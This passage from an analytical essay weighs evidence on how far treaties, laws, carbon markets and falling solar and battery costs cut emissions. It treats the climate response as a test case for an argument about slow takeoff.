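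Which of these explanations is right affects premise 4 of the slow-takeoff argument. If people in general cannot act on distant dangers, the climate failure should carry over fairly directly to other dangers. If particular interest groups blocked action because they stood to lose by it and would suffer little of the harm from climate change, the lesson for another danger depends on who stands to gain and lose there.

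### What economists found about Kyoto

Emissions rose after Kyoto, but they might have risen faster without it. Economists have tried to find out by comparing countries that took on targets with countries that did not. Their estimates range from no effect to a 7–10% cut in emissions in the countries with targets.

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compared 40 countries' average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007, after most governments had ratified. Emissions per person grew by about 4% in countries with Kyoto targets and by 20% in the others. Kyoto does not account for the whole gap, because governments that already expected their emissions to fall had less to lose by signing.

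The two economists therefore looked for something that predicts whether a country took on a target but has no effect of its own on emissions. They mainly used membership of the International Criminal Court, which the same treaty-minded governments tend to join. They estimate that Kyoto lowered domestic emissions by about 7% compared with having no target. Consumption-based emissions did not fall, and their fullest estimate shows a rise of almost 9%, though the statistical evidence for it is weak. Net imports of CO2 embodied in goods rose by about 17 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions. If these estimates are right, countries with targets reduced emissions at home but bought more carbon-intensive goods from abroad.

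There are two reasons to be cautious about the economists' results. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, just before most governments ratified Kyoto, so the effect of its export boom is hard to separate from that of the treaty. The results hold when China is left out of the 40 countries, but the others were still buying Chinese goods. The data also stop in 2007, the year before the targets first applied.

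Almer and Winkler reject the 7% figure in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015), a working paper that became a journal article in 2017. Emissions had been roughly flat in countries with targets and rising in the others since well before 1997. Comparisons like the one above are valid only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without Kyoto, so using them here means counting a divergence that was already under way as an effect of the treaty.

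Their alternative is to build a "synthetic" twin for each country. The twin of Canada, for example, is a weighted average of places without targets, with the weights chosen so that the twin's emissions and economy match Canada's as closely as possible before ratification. If *Y* is Canada's emissions in a later year, *Y*ⱼ the emissions of place *j* and *w*ⱼ its weight, the effect of Kyoto in that year is

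*Y* − Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ.

Almer and Winkler did this for 15 Western countries, once with twins made from other countries and once with twins made from American states. They also built twins for places that had no target, and used the 19 best-matched places as a comparison. They counted a country's gap as significant only if it was larger than all 19 of the comparison gaps, after adjusting for how well each twin had matched beforehand. They found no lasting reduction in any of the 15 countries, and the only significant cut was in Belgium, in a single year. Finland, Norway and Spain emitted significantly more than their American-state twins in at least four years.

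The method removes old trends well but is very imprecise for single countries. When Britain's twin is built from other countries, Britain's emissions in 2010 exceed the twin's by more than half of Britain's base-year emissions. Even that gap is not statistically significant, because places without targets diverged just as far from their own twins, so the test could hardly detect a cut of 7%.

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related technique to estimate the effect for all the ratifying countries together, and found their emissions about 7% below what they would have been without the treaty. In *Yes, it was a success*, an interview with Climate Foresight, Maamoun explains the disagreement by saying that each country's effort under the treaty depends on the others', so they should be judged as a group. There is also a statistical reason, since averaging over many countries cancels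 out much of the noise that hides a small effect in each country's results.

The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A cut of several per cent in domestic emissions is plausible, and Almer and Winkler's results do not rule it out. Winkler more or less allows for this in Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn't successful*, calling any reductions minimal. Maamoun's estimate does not show how much of the cut came from emissions moving abroad, and Aichele and Felbermayr's answer to that question is the most damaging for Kyoto.

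Even a cut of 7% is small on a world scale. If the thirty countries in de Silva and Tenreyro's calculation emitted 8.9 billion tonnes in 2012, 7% less than they would have without Kyoto, the protocol was reducing emissions by about 0.7 billion tonnes a year. China's annual emissions grew by more than three times that amount between the signing of the protocol and its entry into force.

### Whether the treaties prepared the ground for later cuts

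Defenders of the treaties argue that the lessons and institutions they produced mattered more than the emissions they cut. Maamoun argues that governments learned from Kyoto's flaws, such as limits so loose that some countries could meet them without effort, and now tackle climate change more directly as a result. The economist Winkler partly agrees, crediting Kyoto in Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* with showing that countries could agree on climate goals and even meet them. Despite its criticism, Stoddard's group accepts that the convention established systems of reporting and monitoring and that national climate laws multiplied after the main events in the negotiations.

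The timing of national climate laws is consistent with the treaties having encouraged them. De Silva and Tenreyro count 109 climate laws and policies from the 1990s, 548 from the 2000s and 1,118 from the 2010s. Their list omits measures that governments later repealed, so it somewhat undercounts the early decades. The timing doesn't prove that the treaties caused the laws, because the scientific evidence was also getting stronger and voters were paying more attention. De Silva and Tenreyro also find that the total number of laws and policies had only a small effect on emissions, whereas carbon taxes and emissions trading made a material difference.

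Emissions trading is the best evidence for the reply. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 to help meet its Kyoto target, and such a market needs reliable records of how much each participant emits.

Official emissions figures are a weaker defence of the treaties. UNFCCC's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024) reports that countries in Kyoto's second round emitted on average 22% less in 2013–2020 than in 1990. The reporting works, since nobody could have calculated this figure without national inventories, but the figure does not show that the second round caused the fall. The targets had no legal force until the last day of the period, and the 1990 baseline includes emissions from the industries of communist Eastern Europe.

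Governments also discarded some of what they had built. The Paris Agreement kept reporting requirements but not binding national targets, and the electronic log that tracked trades in Kyoto credits closed on 31 March 2026.

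## Emissions peak and fall in rich countries

While global emissions rose under the treaties, emissions in many rich countries fell. These declines are the main evidence that the response to climate warnings partly succeeded, but they support that view only if people cut emissions because of the warnings. Some of the declines began before any government had a climate policy.

### How far emissions have fallen

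The table gives territorial fossil CO2 emissions in billions of tonnes a year. For the EU, the United States and Japan, the latest level is CSIRO's figure for the economy's share of world emissions multiplied by the projected 2026 world total of 38.2 billion tonnes. The British level is for 2024.

| Economy | Peak | Emissions at the peak | Latest emissions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (today's 27 members) | about 1980 | 4.1 | 2.3 | over 40% |
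| United Kingdom | early 1970s | 0.66 | 0.3 | about 55% |
| United States | about 2005 | 6.1 | 5.0 | about 19% |
| Japan | 2013 | 1.3 | 0.95 | about 27% |

Emissions in Britain and the EU had peaked by about the time of the Charney report, so climate warnings cannot explain why they stopped rising. Japan's emissions peaked in 2013, after it shut its nuclear reactors following the 2011 Fukushima accident and burned more gas and coal. Part of the fall since then comes from restarting some of those reactors, so measuring from the peak overstates Japan's progress.

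In the United States, cheap shale gas began to displace coal in power stations in the late 2000s, and wind and solar later took a growing share. The country never had a national carbon price. Emissions can rise again when gas becomes more expensive. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that American coal emissions spiked in 2025 because gas was expensive and the weather was cold. The project expects total emissions to fall in 2026 by 1.3% in the United States, 1.5% in the EU and 1% in Japan. The EU and Britain have made the fastest cuts of any major economies, according to Climate Solutions News, but their cuts have slowed recently.

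Many smaller economies have done the same. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil CO2 emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing, up from 22 in the decade before. These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil CO2. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a looser test in its 2026 Emissions Gap Report, *The point of return*, counting any country whose greenhouse gas emissions fell, whether or not its economy grew. According to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, and 124 increased theirs, by 7.2 billion.

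### What is left when imports are counted

Rich countries could have achieved these falls by closing factories and importing the goods instead, as Aichele and Felbermayr's results suggest some did under Kyoto. Consumption-based emissions are higher than territorial ones in all four economies, in recent years by about a tenth in the United States, slightly more in Japan, around a fifth in the EU and over two-fifths in Britain.

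The gap between consumption-based and territorial emissions cancels a fall in territorial emissions only if it widens. Suppose a country's territorial emissions drop from 100 tonnes to 60 while its net imports of CO2 stay at 20. Its consumption-based emissions then drop from 120 to 80, which is still a cut of 40 tonnes, but a 33% cut instead of 40%.

In Britain, the gap between territorial and consumption-based CO2 emissions widened for years and then stopped growing. Between 1990 and 2007, territorial emissions fell by about 6% while consumption-based emissions rose. Since 2007, territorial emissions have fallen by more than two-fifths and consumption-based emissions by about a third, so most of the later fall did not come from moving emissions abroad. The timing fits the history of trade. Manufacturing moved to China fastest in the years after China joined the World Trade Organization,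 and the CO2 embodied in rich countries' net imports stopped growing around the time of the financial crisis.

Hubacek and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of decoupling consumption-based CO2 emissions from economic growth*, studied 116 countries between 2015 and 2018. They found 32 whose territorial emissions fell while the economy grew, and 23 whose consumption-based emissions did. Over only three years, a mild winter or two could put a country on either list. The IPCC's 2022 assessment found at least 18 countries where both territorial greenhouse gas emissions and consumption-based CO2 emissions had kept falling for more than ten years. Offshoring therefore explains only part of the decline in rich countries, mostly the part before about 2007.

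### Why British emissions fell

Britain has cut its emissions more than most large economies and keeps good records, which makes it a useful case for separating the causes of falling emissions. Its greenhouse gas emissions fell from about 810 million tonnes in 1990 to about 370 million in 2024. Power stations account for nearly two-fifths of that fall and industry for about a quarter. Landfill sites, coal mines, gas pipes and refineries together account for a little over a fifth. Transport, heating and farming contributed much less.

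**Coal-to-gas switching and renewables.** Between 1990 and 2024, annual electricity generation from coal and oil fell by roughly 235 terawatt hours (TWh). Gas generation rose by about 85 TWh and renewable generation by about 140, while nuclear generation fell by 25 and the country's total generation fell by 35. We can estimate the CO2 saved by assuming that coal and oil plants emit 0.9 tonnes per megawatt hour and gas plants 0.4. How much of the saving came from gas and how much from renewables still depends on what renewables replaced. Each megawatt hour of renewable generation saved 0.9 tonnes if it replaced coal directly, but only 0.4 if gas would otherwise have replaced all the coal.

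| Change, 1990–2024 | CO2 saved if renewables replaced coal | CO2 saved if renewables replaced gas |
|---|---|---|
| Gas instead of coal | 43 million tonnes | 118 million tonnes |
| More renewable power | 126 | 56 |
| Less electricity generated | 32 | 14 |
| Less nuclear power | −23 | −10 |
| Total | 178 | 178 |

The total is close to the official fall of about 165 million tonnes, but the credit for renewables more than doubles from one column to the other. Measurements can't show which column is right, because that depends on what power companies would have built otherwise. Anyone who says that gas, or wind, "caused" a given percentage of the fall in Britain's emissions has chosen between the columns, often without mentioning it. The official accounts also count burning wood as emitting no CO2, and wood and other plant matter supply over a quarter of Britain's renewable electricity.

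The dates help a little in judging how much climate policy contributed to the fall in Britain's power-station emissions. Companies built most of the gas plants in the 1990s, after the government privatised the electricity industry, because North Sea gas was cheap and the plants were quick to build. Concern about the climate had little influence on those decisions. Power stations emitted about 205 million tonnes of CO2 in 1990, about 160 million in 2012 and less than 40 million in 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the fall came after 2012, when the government was subsidising renewables and charging power companies for CO2 on top of the EU's carbon price. Coal supplied about 40% of British electricity in 2012 and about 2% in 2019, and the last coal plant closed in September 2024.

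Leroutier (2022, *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*) estimated the effect of the extra charge by comparing the British power sector with a synthetic version built from the power sectors of other European countries. Between 2013 and 2017, British emissions were on average 20–26% below those of the synthetic version, and Leroutier attributes at least four-fifths of that gap to the charge. The exact share is uncertain because other British policies began at about the same time. EU rules against acid rain and smog added to the charge's effect, because they had already given owners of old coal plants a choice between fitting expensive filters and closing.

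**Efficiency.** The British economy has grown by roughly three-quarters since 1990, yet the country generates less electricity now. Better appliances, lighting and motors explain much of this, though Britain also imports more electricity than it used to. Households burn over a quarter less gas than at their 2004 peak because of insulation, higher prices and a 2005 rule that made efficient boilers standard. The table measures change since 1990, so it understates efficiency by leaving out the growth in demand that efficiency prevented.

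Britain's industrial emissions fell by more than two-thirds. Some chemical works fitted equipment that destroys potent greenhouse gases in their waste, and many factories became more efficient. But Britain makes less than a quarter of the steel it made in 1990 and imports more of what it uses. Closures of this kind are the main reason emissions within Britain have fallen more than emissions from the goods and services it consumes.

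British emissions fell by nearly 9% in 2009, during the financial crisis, and rose by about 3% the next year. The recession explains the sudden drop, and the weak growth that followed helped to keep emissions down. But the recession cannot explain why emissions are so far below their 2007 level now that the economy is larger than it was then.

Climate policy therefore probably deserves credit for the growth of renewables and the speed of coal's disappearance after 2012, but little for the gas plants of the 1990s or most of the closures in heavy industry. It deserves only part of the credit for the fall in landfill methane, since the government taxed landfill partly to save space and reduce pollution.

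### Studies of laws, carbon markets and policy packages

One country's history cannot show how much policy achieves in general, so researchers have tried to measure this by comparing places, industries or firms that faced a policy with others that did not.

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, compared the number of climate laws in 133 countries with their CO2 emissions per unit of economic output from 1999 to 2016. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for shocks that hit all countries in the same year. Each new law was associated with a reduction in emissions per unit of output of 0.78% in its first three years and 1.79% after that. On this estimate, a country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about 17% less than it would with none. Across all countries, they estimated that the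 laws reduced CO2 emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, about a sixth of that year's fossil emissions, and by 38 billion tonnes over the whole period.

The estimate treats every law alike, whether it sets up a committee or closes coal plants. As with Kyoto, governments may also commit themselves when emissions are already falling, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes an existing trend to the laws. De Silva and Tenreyro found that the total number of laws had only a small effect. For these reasons, the figure of 5.9 billion tonnes looks more like an upper estimate than a central one.

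The EU carbon market limits total emissions from power stations, heavy industry and, since 2012, flights within Europe. Companies must hold a permit for every tonne they emit. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) uses emissions from sectors outside the market to estimate what the covered sectors would have emitted without it. The estimated saving was about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. The recession had left companies with more permits than they needed, and permits were cheap for most of those years. Bayer and Aklin suggest that companies cut emissions anyway because they expected the rules to tighten.

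Like the simpler comparisons of Kyoto countries, this one assumes parallel trends, which is doubtful here. Recessions reduce steel and cement production more than farming or heating, and governments were subsidising renewables in the power sector at the same time. Either difference would make the market look more effective than it was.

Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, avoided some of these problems by comparing individual firms. They matched French manufacturers covered by the market with similar ones that it left out, usually because their plants were too small. The covered firms cut their CO2 emissions by 14–16% relative to the others without detectable loss of output. The researchers found that covered firms had invested in cleaner equipment, and they found no sign that firms had moved dirty production to suppliers outside the market.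 This is the best single piece of evidence against the view that Europe cut its emissions mostly by moving them abroad. But it comes from one country's manufacturers, and the very largest emitters have no similar firms outside the market to be compared with.

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach, looking first for sudden falls in emissions and then for policies that might explain them. They used an algorithm to search emissions records from 41 countries and four sectors (electricity, industry, buildings and transport) for falls that growth, weather and trends shared with other countries could not explain. Of the 69 they found, 63 came close in time to a new or stronger policy in a database of about 1,500 climate policies. Most of these 63 involved several policies together, such as Britain's mix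 of a carbon price, renewable subsidies and a plan to end coal power. Bans and subsidies seldom produced a large fall without a price or tax alongside them.

Some of the 63 matches are probably coincidences. The 1,500 policies average about nine for each of the 164 series, or one every two to three years. If policies were timed at random, a break unrelated to policy would have about an even chance of falling within two years after a policy, and about a three-in-four chance of falling within two years before or after one. Policies tend to cluster, which lowers those odds, and 63 matches out of 69 is clearly better than chance. A more serious limitation is that the method cannot detect slow effects. A policy that lowers emissions by 1% a year for twenty years produces no break, so the study cannot show that the other policies failed. The successes it found cut emissions by a total of 0.6 to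 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2.

UNEP's 2026 report gives the same two numbers. Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026) quotes it as counting 69 large falls in emissions between 2000 and 2020, 63 of them within two years of a new or stronger policy. The match is too exact to be an independent finding. UNEP also reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. EconoTimes's *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that electricity policies kept the sector's emissions 9% on average below what they would have been, and that carbon taxes and carbon markets achieved reductions of 5–13% in the sectors they covered. UNEP warns that the evaluations come from particular countries, sectors and periods, so the averages may not hold elsewhere.

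The IPCC's estimate calls for similar caution. Its 2022 assessment concluded, with medium confidence, that policies were avoiding several billion tonnes of emissions a year. It added up studies of separate measures to reach at least 1.8 billion tonnes, and it used Eskander and Fankhauser's figure of 5.9 billion for the effect of laws. Hoppe and colleagues' range of 2 to 7 billion tonnes is broadly consistent with both. But the estimates draw on overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

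The better studies mostly find that a single policy cuts the emissions it covers by 5% to 25%, far less than the fall of about 80% in British power emissions. Several policies together can do more. Four that each cut emissions by 10% would cut them by 34% if their effects were independent, but nobody has shown that the effects combine this way. Policy probably caused a substantial part of the fall in rich countries' emissions since about 2005, with fuel prices, slower growth and the decline of heavy industry causing much of the rest.

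Many of the policies were also meant to improve energy security, clean the air or create jobs, so only part of their effect can be attributed to the warnings. The carbon market is the easiest to attribute to them, because a government has no reason to charge for CO2 except the climate.

### Are the falls fast enough, and do they matter?

Critics can accept all this and still argue that the cuts are too slow. UNEP calculates that the world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035 to limit warming to a peak of 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Hardly any country has cut emissions that fast outside a war, a collapse or a pandemic. The IPCC found that the countries with the fastest cuts sustained about 4% a year for several years. American CO2 emissions have fallen by about 1% a year since their peak, and Japanese emissions by a little over 2%.

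The comparison looks better against the looser goal of staying below 2°C. UNEP's scenario for that goal requires a 24% cut by 2035, or about 2.7% a year, and British CO2 emissions have fallen faster than that since 2007. But these rates are global averages, and rich countries must cut faster than average if poorer ones are to have more time, as every climate treaty since 1992 has accepted. By that standard, Britain is perhaps cutting fast enough for 2°C, but the United States clearly is not. Earlier delay also raised the rate of cuts needed to meet the same temperature goal, which supports the failure reading even for countries that have since performed well.

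A more serious objection is that growth elsewhere has exceeded these falls. Annual emissions in the table's four economies have fallen by a total of about 3.6 billion tonnes, each measured from its own peak, while China's have grown by more than 6 billion tonnes since 2005 alone. The Global Carbon Project expects Indian emissions to rise by 4.4% in 2026, or about 0.13 billion tonnes, compared with a combined fall of about 0.11 billion in the United States, the EU and Japan.

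Defenders of the partial-success reading can answer that the rich countries' cuts did not cause most of that growth. People in China and India were becoming less poor and would have used more energy anyway, so without the cuts the world total would be higher. This answer is sound, and the evidence on imports supports it for the period since 2007. But it defends only the policies. Warming depends on total emissions, so the total is the right measure of whether humanity used its warning time. The rich countries' cuts could still matter beyond their borders if they made clean technology cheap enough for others to adopt, and China is the place to look for evidence of that.

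### China's plateau

China produces 32% of the world's fossil CO2, more than the four economies in the table combined. A 1% change in its emissions has about the same effect on the atmosphere as a 5% change in the EU's. After decades of growth, China's emissions have been roughly level for more than two years.

In *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026), Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, describes China's emissions as "flat or falling" since March 2024. Live Science's *China's carbon emissions may have reached a critical turning point* puts the fall for 2025 at about 0.3%. Emissions rose at the start of 2026, when power grids failed to use much of the available wind and solar power. They then fell by 1% in the second quarter and 3.1% in the third, leaving the total for the first nine months 0.5% lower than a year earlier.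 Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) links the second-quarter fall to the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

The Global Carbon Project instead describes the same period as two years of low growth followed by a projected fall of 0.9% in 2026. It expects Chinese coal emissions to rise slightly for the year, while Myllyvirta finds that coal use fell by 3% in the third quarter. Part of the difference comes from comparing a quarter with a year. The rest involves changes of less than 1%, and China's coal statistics have needed large revisions before. In both accounts rapid growth has stopped, but neither establishes that emissions have peaked.

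Some causes of the third-quarter fall should last. Output from solar, wind and nuclear plants rose by 110 TWh from a year earlier, more than twice the growth in electricity demand, so coal plants ran less. Electric vehicles made up 67% of passenger car sales in September and half of heavy truck sales, and oil use in transport fell by 9%. Other causes may be temporary. The Gulf crisis made oil expensive, the economy was slowing, and high coal prices held back factories that turn coal into chemicals. The long construction slump has cut demand for steel and cement, but a large enough government stimulus could revive construction.

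China also continues to build coal power stations at close to a record rate. Myllyvirta points out that they run for fewer hours each year, which reduces their profits. Idle plants emit nothing, but they give their owners and local governments a reason to resist further cuts. Glen Peters of the Norwegian research centre CICERO, quoted by the Global Carbon Project, says that a one-year drop in emissions is a peak only if structural change caused it. By that test China's emissions have probably peaked, but confirming this will take another two or three years of data, including some from a period of normal oil prices.

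If the plateau holds, it will weaken the objection that growth elsewhere cancels the rich countries' cuts, because China accounted for most of that growth. It is harder to say how far the plateau would count as a response to climate warnings. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that UNEP credits a combination of climate, energy, environmental and industrial policy with slowing the growth of Chinese emissions. China's leaders wanted cleaner air over their cities, less dependence on imported oil and a lead in new export industries, and might have backed solar panels and electric cars for those reasons alone. But Germany and other rich countries had already created the first large markets for solar panels, with subsidies they justified largely on climate grounds.

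## Solar, wind and batteries become cheap

China could build so many solar plants, wind farms and electric cars because they had become cheap. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by 89% between 2010 and 2025. The decline is probably the best evidence for partial success, because it changes every country's choices, even in countries that have never had a serious climate policy. Whether it counts as a response to the climate warnings depends on who paid to bring the costs down and why.

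### How costs fall as production grows

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building a plane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. That percentage is the *learning rate*. If *C*₀ is the starting cost, *L* the learning rate and *n* the number of doublings, the later cost is

*C* = *C*₀ × (1 − *L*)ⁿ.

At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls to 80% of its original level after one doubling of cumulative production, 64% after two, and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) after ten.

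Ten doublings multiply total production by 1,024. A tiny industry can do that in a couple of decades, but a large one runs out of customers first. Costs therefore fall more slowly as a technology matures, even if the learning rate stays the same.

Solar panels have followed the formula fairly closely. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the learning rate for solar panels at about 20% since the 1970s, and most estimates for lithium-ion batteries are similar. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar energy production grew by 44% a year for three decades. At that pace production doubles every 1.9 years, so a 20% learning rate implies that costs fall by about 11% a year, and the measured fall was close to 10%.

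Most technologies do not get cheaper like this. Way and colleagues find that coal, oil and gas cost about as much now, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago, because companies get better at extraction but use up the easiest deposits. Equipment for capturing CO2 has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar cells and batteries are small, identical products that factories make by the million, so manufacturers get many chances to improve them, whereas a nuclear plant is a huge construction project that takes years. Wind turbines fall in between. Their makers cut costs largely by building bigger turbines, since doubling the length of the blades quadruples the area they sweep, and taller towers reach faster wind.

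### What they cost now

The first three rows below give the average cost of electricity from new plants, which is a plant's lifetime costs, including financing, divided by all the electricity it generates. These figures and the grid battery figure come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The last row gives the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack from a survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, as reported in EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

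| Technology | Latest cost | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | $44 per megawatt hour (2025) | −89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt hour (2025) | −71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt hour (2025) | −63% |
| Four-hour grid battery, installed | $140 per kilowatt hour of storage (2025) | −95% |
| Lithium-ion battery pack | $117 per kilowatt hour of storage (2026) | −92% |

More than 90% of the large renewable plants that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil alternative. The world added over 500 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity that year and about 160 GW of wind.

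World solar capacity grew about sixtyfold between 2010 and 2025, or nearly six doublings. An 89% fall in cost over six doublings implies a learning rate of about 30%, well above the long-run figure for panels. Cheaper finance, better sites and a price war explain some of the difference. Dardour and colleagues attribute the roughly two-thirds drop in panel prices between 2022 and 2024 mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which left manufacturers selling at close to cost.

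Prices cannot keep falling for that reason, and there are signs that the steepest part of the decline is over. Solar electricity cost the same in 2025 as in 2024 because higher financing costs offset the savings from cheaper equipment. The average outside China was $55. IRENA expects the cost of building solar plants to fall by about 40% by 2035, roughly half the percentage fall since 2010.

Battery packs became 5% more expensive in 2026, only the second rise since BloombergNEF's survey began in 2010. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) attributes the rise to unexpectedly strong demand for grid storage and more expensive raw materials. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Despite the higher price, it expects the world to install 45% more storage in 2026 than in 2025 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*).

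### From satellites to Chinese factories

The policy researcher Gregory Nemet interviewed 75 people in 18 countries to find out why solar power became cheap. His book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* describes a sequence in which the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China each contributed something different.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Hardly anyone except satellite builders could afford one. In a review with the same title as Nemet's book, Bistline puts the cost of solar electricity at $300,000 per megawatt hour in its first commercial use, in 1957.

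The 1973 oil embargo made solar power a government priority. WPR reports that the United States spent $2 billion on solar research between 1975 and 1985. Federal agencies also bought panels to give manufacturers a market. Support then shrank under President Reagan. Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, continued to develop solar power. Its electronics companies put solar cells into calculators and other small products in the 1980s, and in 1994 the government began the first large programme of rooftop subsidies. It reduced the rebate on a schedule, so manufacturers had to keep cutting costs to keep their customers.

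A German law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for twenty years and to spread the cost over all electricity customers. The price was initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt hour, more than ten times the wholesale price of electricity. The law quadrupled the market for solar panels, and German engineering companies began to sell automated machines for making them. By the end of 2010, Germany had over two-fifths of the world's solar capacity, despite its cloudy skies.

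Chinese companies bought the German machines and sold panels to German households. Nemet found that almost all of the companies' founders had trained in Australia. One of them, Shi Zhengrong, had studied under the solar researcher Martin Green in Sydney before founding Suntech in 2001. These companies built factories on a scale nobody had tried before. When European demand weakened and the United States imposed tariffs, China's government created a market at home, which has been the world's largest since 2013. In Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, Nemet estimates that about 85% of solar production is now in China.

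### Dividing the credit between research, scale and chance

A learning rate describes how fast costs fall without explaining why. Kavlak and colleagues tried to explain the fall by modelling a solar panel's cost as the sum of silicon, other materials, and costs that depend on factory size, such as labour and machinery. They then calculated how much each change in design or manufacturing had contributed to the fall from $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012 (in 2015 dollars).

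The savings are hard to divide among the changes because the changes multiply each other. Thinner silicon saves less money once silicon is cheap, so the order in which the savings are counted affects the answer. To deal with this, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of each change by a kind of average cost over the period. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that panels converted into electricity rose from 8% to 13%. The logarithm of 13/8 is 0.486 and the average cost was about $12.30 per watt, which gives a saving of about $6 per watt out of a total fall of $25 per watt.

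The researchers then matched each change to a broader cause:

| Cause | Share of the fall in cost, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 22% |
| Learning from routine production | 7% |
| Other causes, such as cheap silicon from the computer chip industry | about 12% |

A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of solar panels a year in 1980, 13 megawatts in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Larger factories account for 8% of the fall in panel costs before 2001 and 36% of the fall after it.

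Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that policies to enlarge the market, such as Germany's, caused about 60% of the total fall. This figure is less secure than the others. The researchers assume that companies did half of the useful research, and that these policies caused all of that company research and all the savings from scale and practice. If company research achieved nothing, which they think unlikely, the share drops to about a third. The second assumption is doubtful for the early years, when many panels went into calculators and remote telephone equipment that needed no subsidy. Those years dominate the result because the study measures the fall in dollars per watt, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. The study also stops in 2012, and by 2025 panels cost only about a tenth as much.

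In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), Martin Green objects that the method misses the "butterfly effect" of people and events that happened to come together, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Green taught some of the people involved, so he knows the story from inside but is also likely to emphasize individuals. Chance certainly affected who built the factories and when, but someone else would probably have supplied cheap panels if they hadn't, because Germany guaranteed the price of solar electricity for twenty years.

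### Forecasts that fell short

In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich governments on energy, projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that total in 2016 and added about twice as much in 2025 alone. The projection assumed no new policies, so part of the gap is due to policies that governments adopted later.

That excuse does not work for cost forecasts. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the kind of energy and economic models that the IPCC relies on, under many different policy assumptions. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, which would have cut the cost by 23% over the ten years. None reached 6% a year, a rate that would have cut it by 46%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year,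 or 80% in total.

The modellers used learning rates. But a model that minimizes the cost of the energy system will switch to solar implausibly fast if solar costs can keep falling, so they limited how quickly the world could build solar plants and set minimum costs for solar. Real prices repeatedly fell below those minimums. Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such minimums exist.

Their own method extends past trends and estimates the likely error. Earlier research had tested it by making some 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, using only the data available at various past dates. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. Applied to the whole energy system, the method gives roughly an 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 would cost less than continuing to rely on them, even without counting climate damage. The expected saving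 is between $5 trillion and $12 trillion, depending on the discount rate.

The track record supports the forecasts of solar and battery costs more strongly than the estimated total saving, which also depends on rebuilding grids and making hydrogen cheaply. Way and colleagues had little data on hydrogen equipment and say their forecasts for it are much less certain.

They also found that a rival rule, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production, forecasts about as well as Wright's. The two rules are almost impossible to tell apart while production is growing exponentially, but they have different implications for policy. Subsidies made solar power cheap sooner if costs fall with production. If costs fall with time alone, Germany paid a great deal for a price drop that would have happened anyway. The evidence on factory size favours production, since companies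 build 1,000-megawatt factories only when they expect customers.

### How much was a response to the warnings?

The evidence that climate warnings helped make solar power cheap comes from the years after 2000. Protecting the climate was a stated purpose of the German law. Energy security was probably not the main reason for paying ten times the going rate for electricity, since Germany is cloudy and has plenty of coal. California and Spain also adopted large solar subsidies in the 2000s, partly to meet climate targets. When Kavlak's study came out, Nemet said in the MIT News article *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* that growing demand had been the main cause of the recent fall in costs, and that policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China had created that demand.

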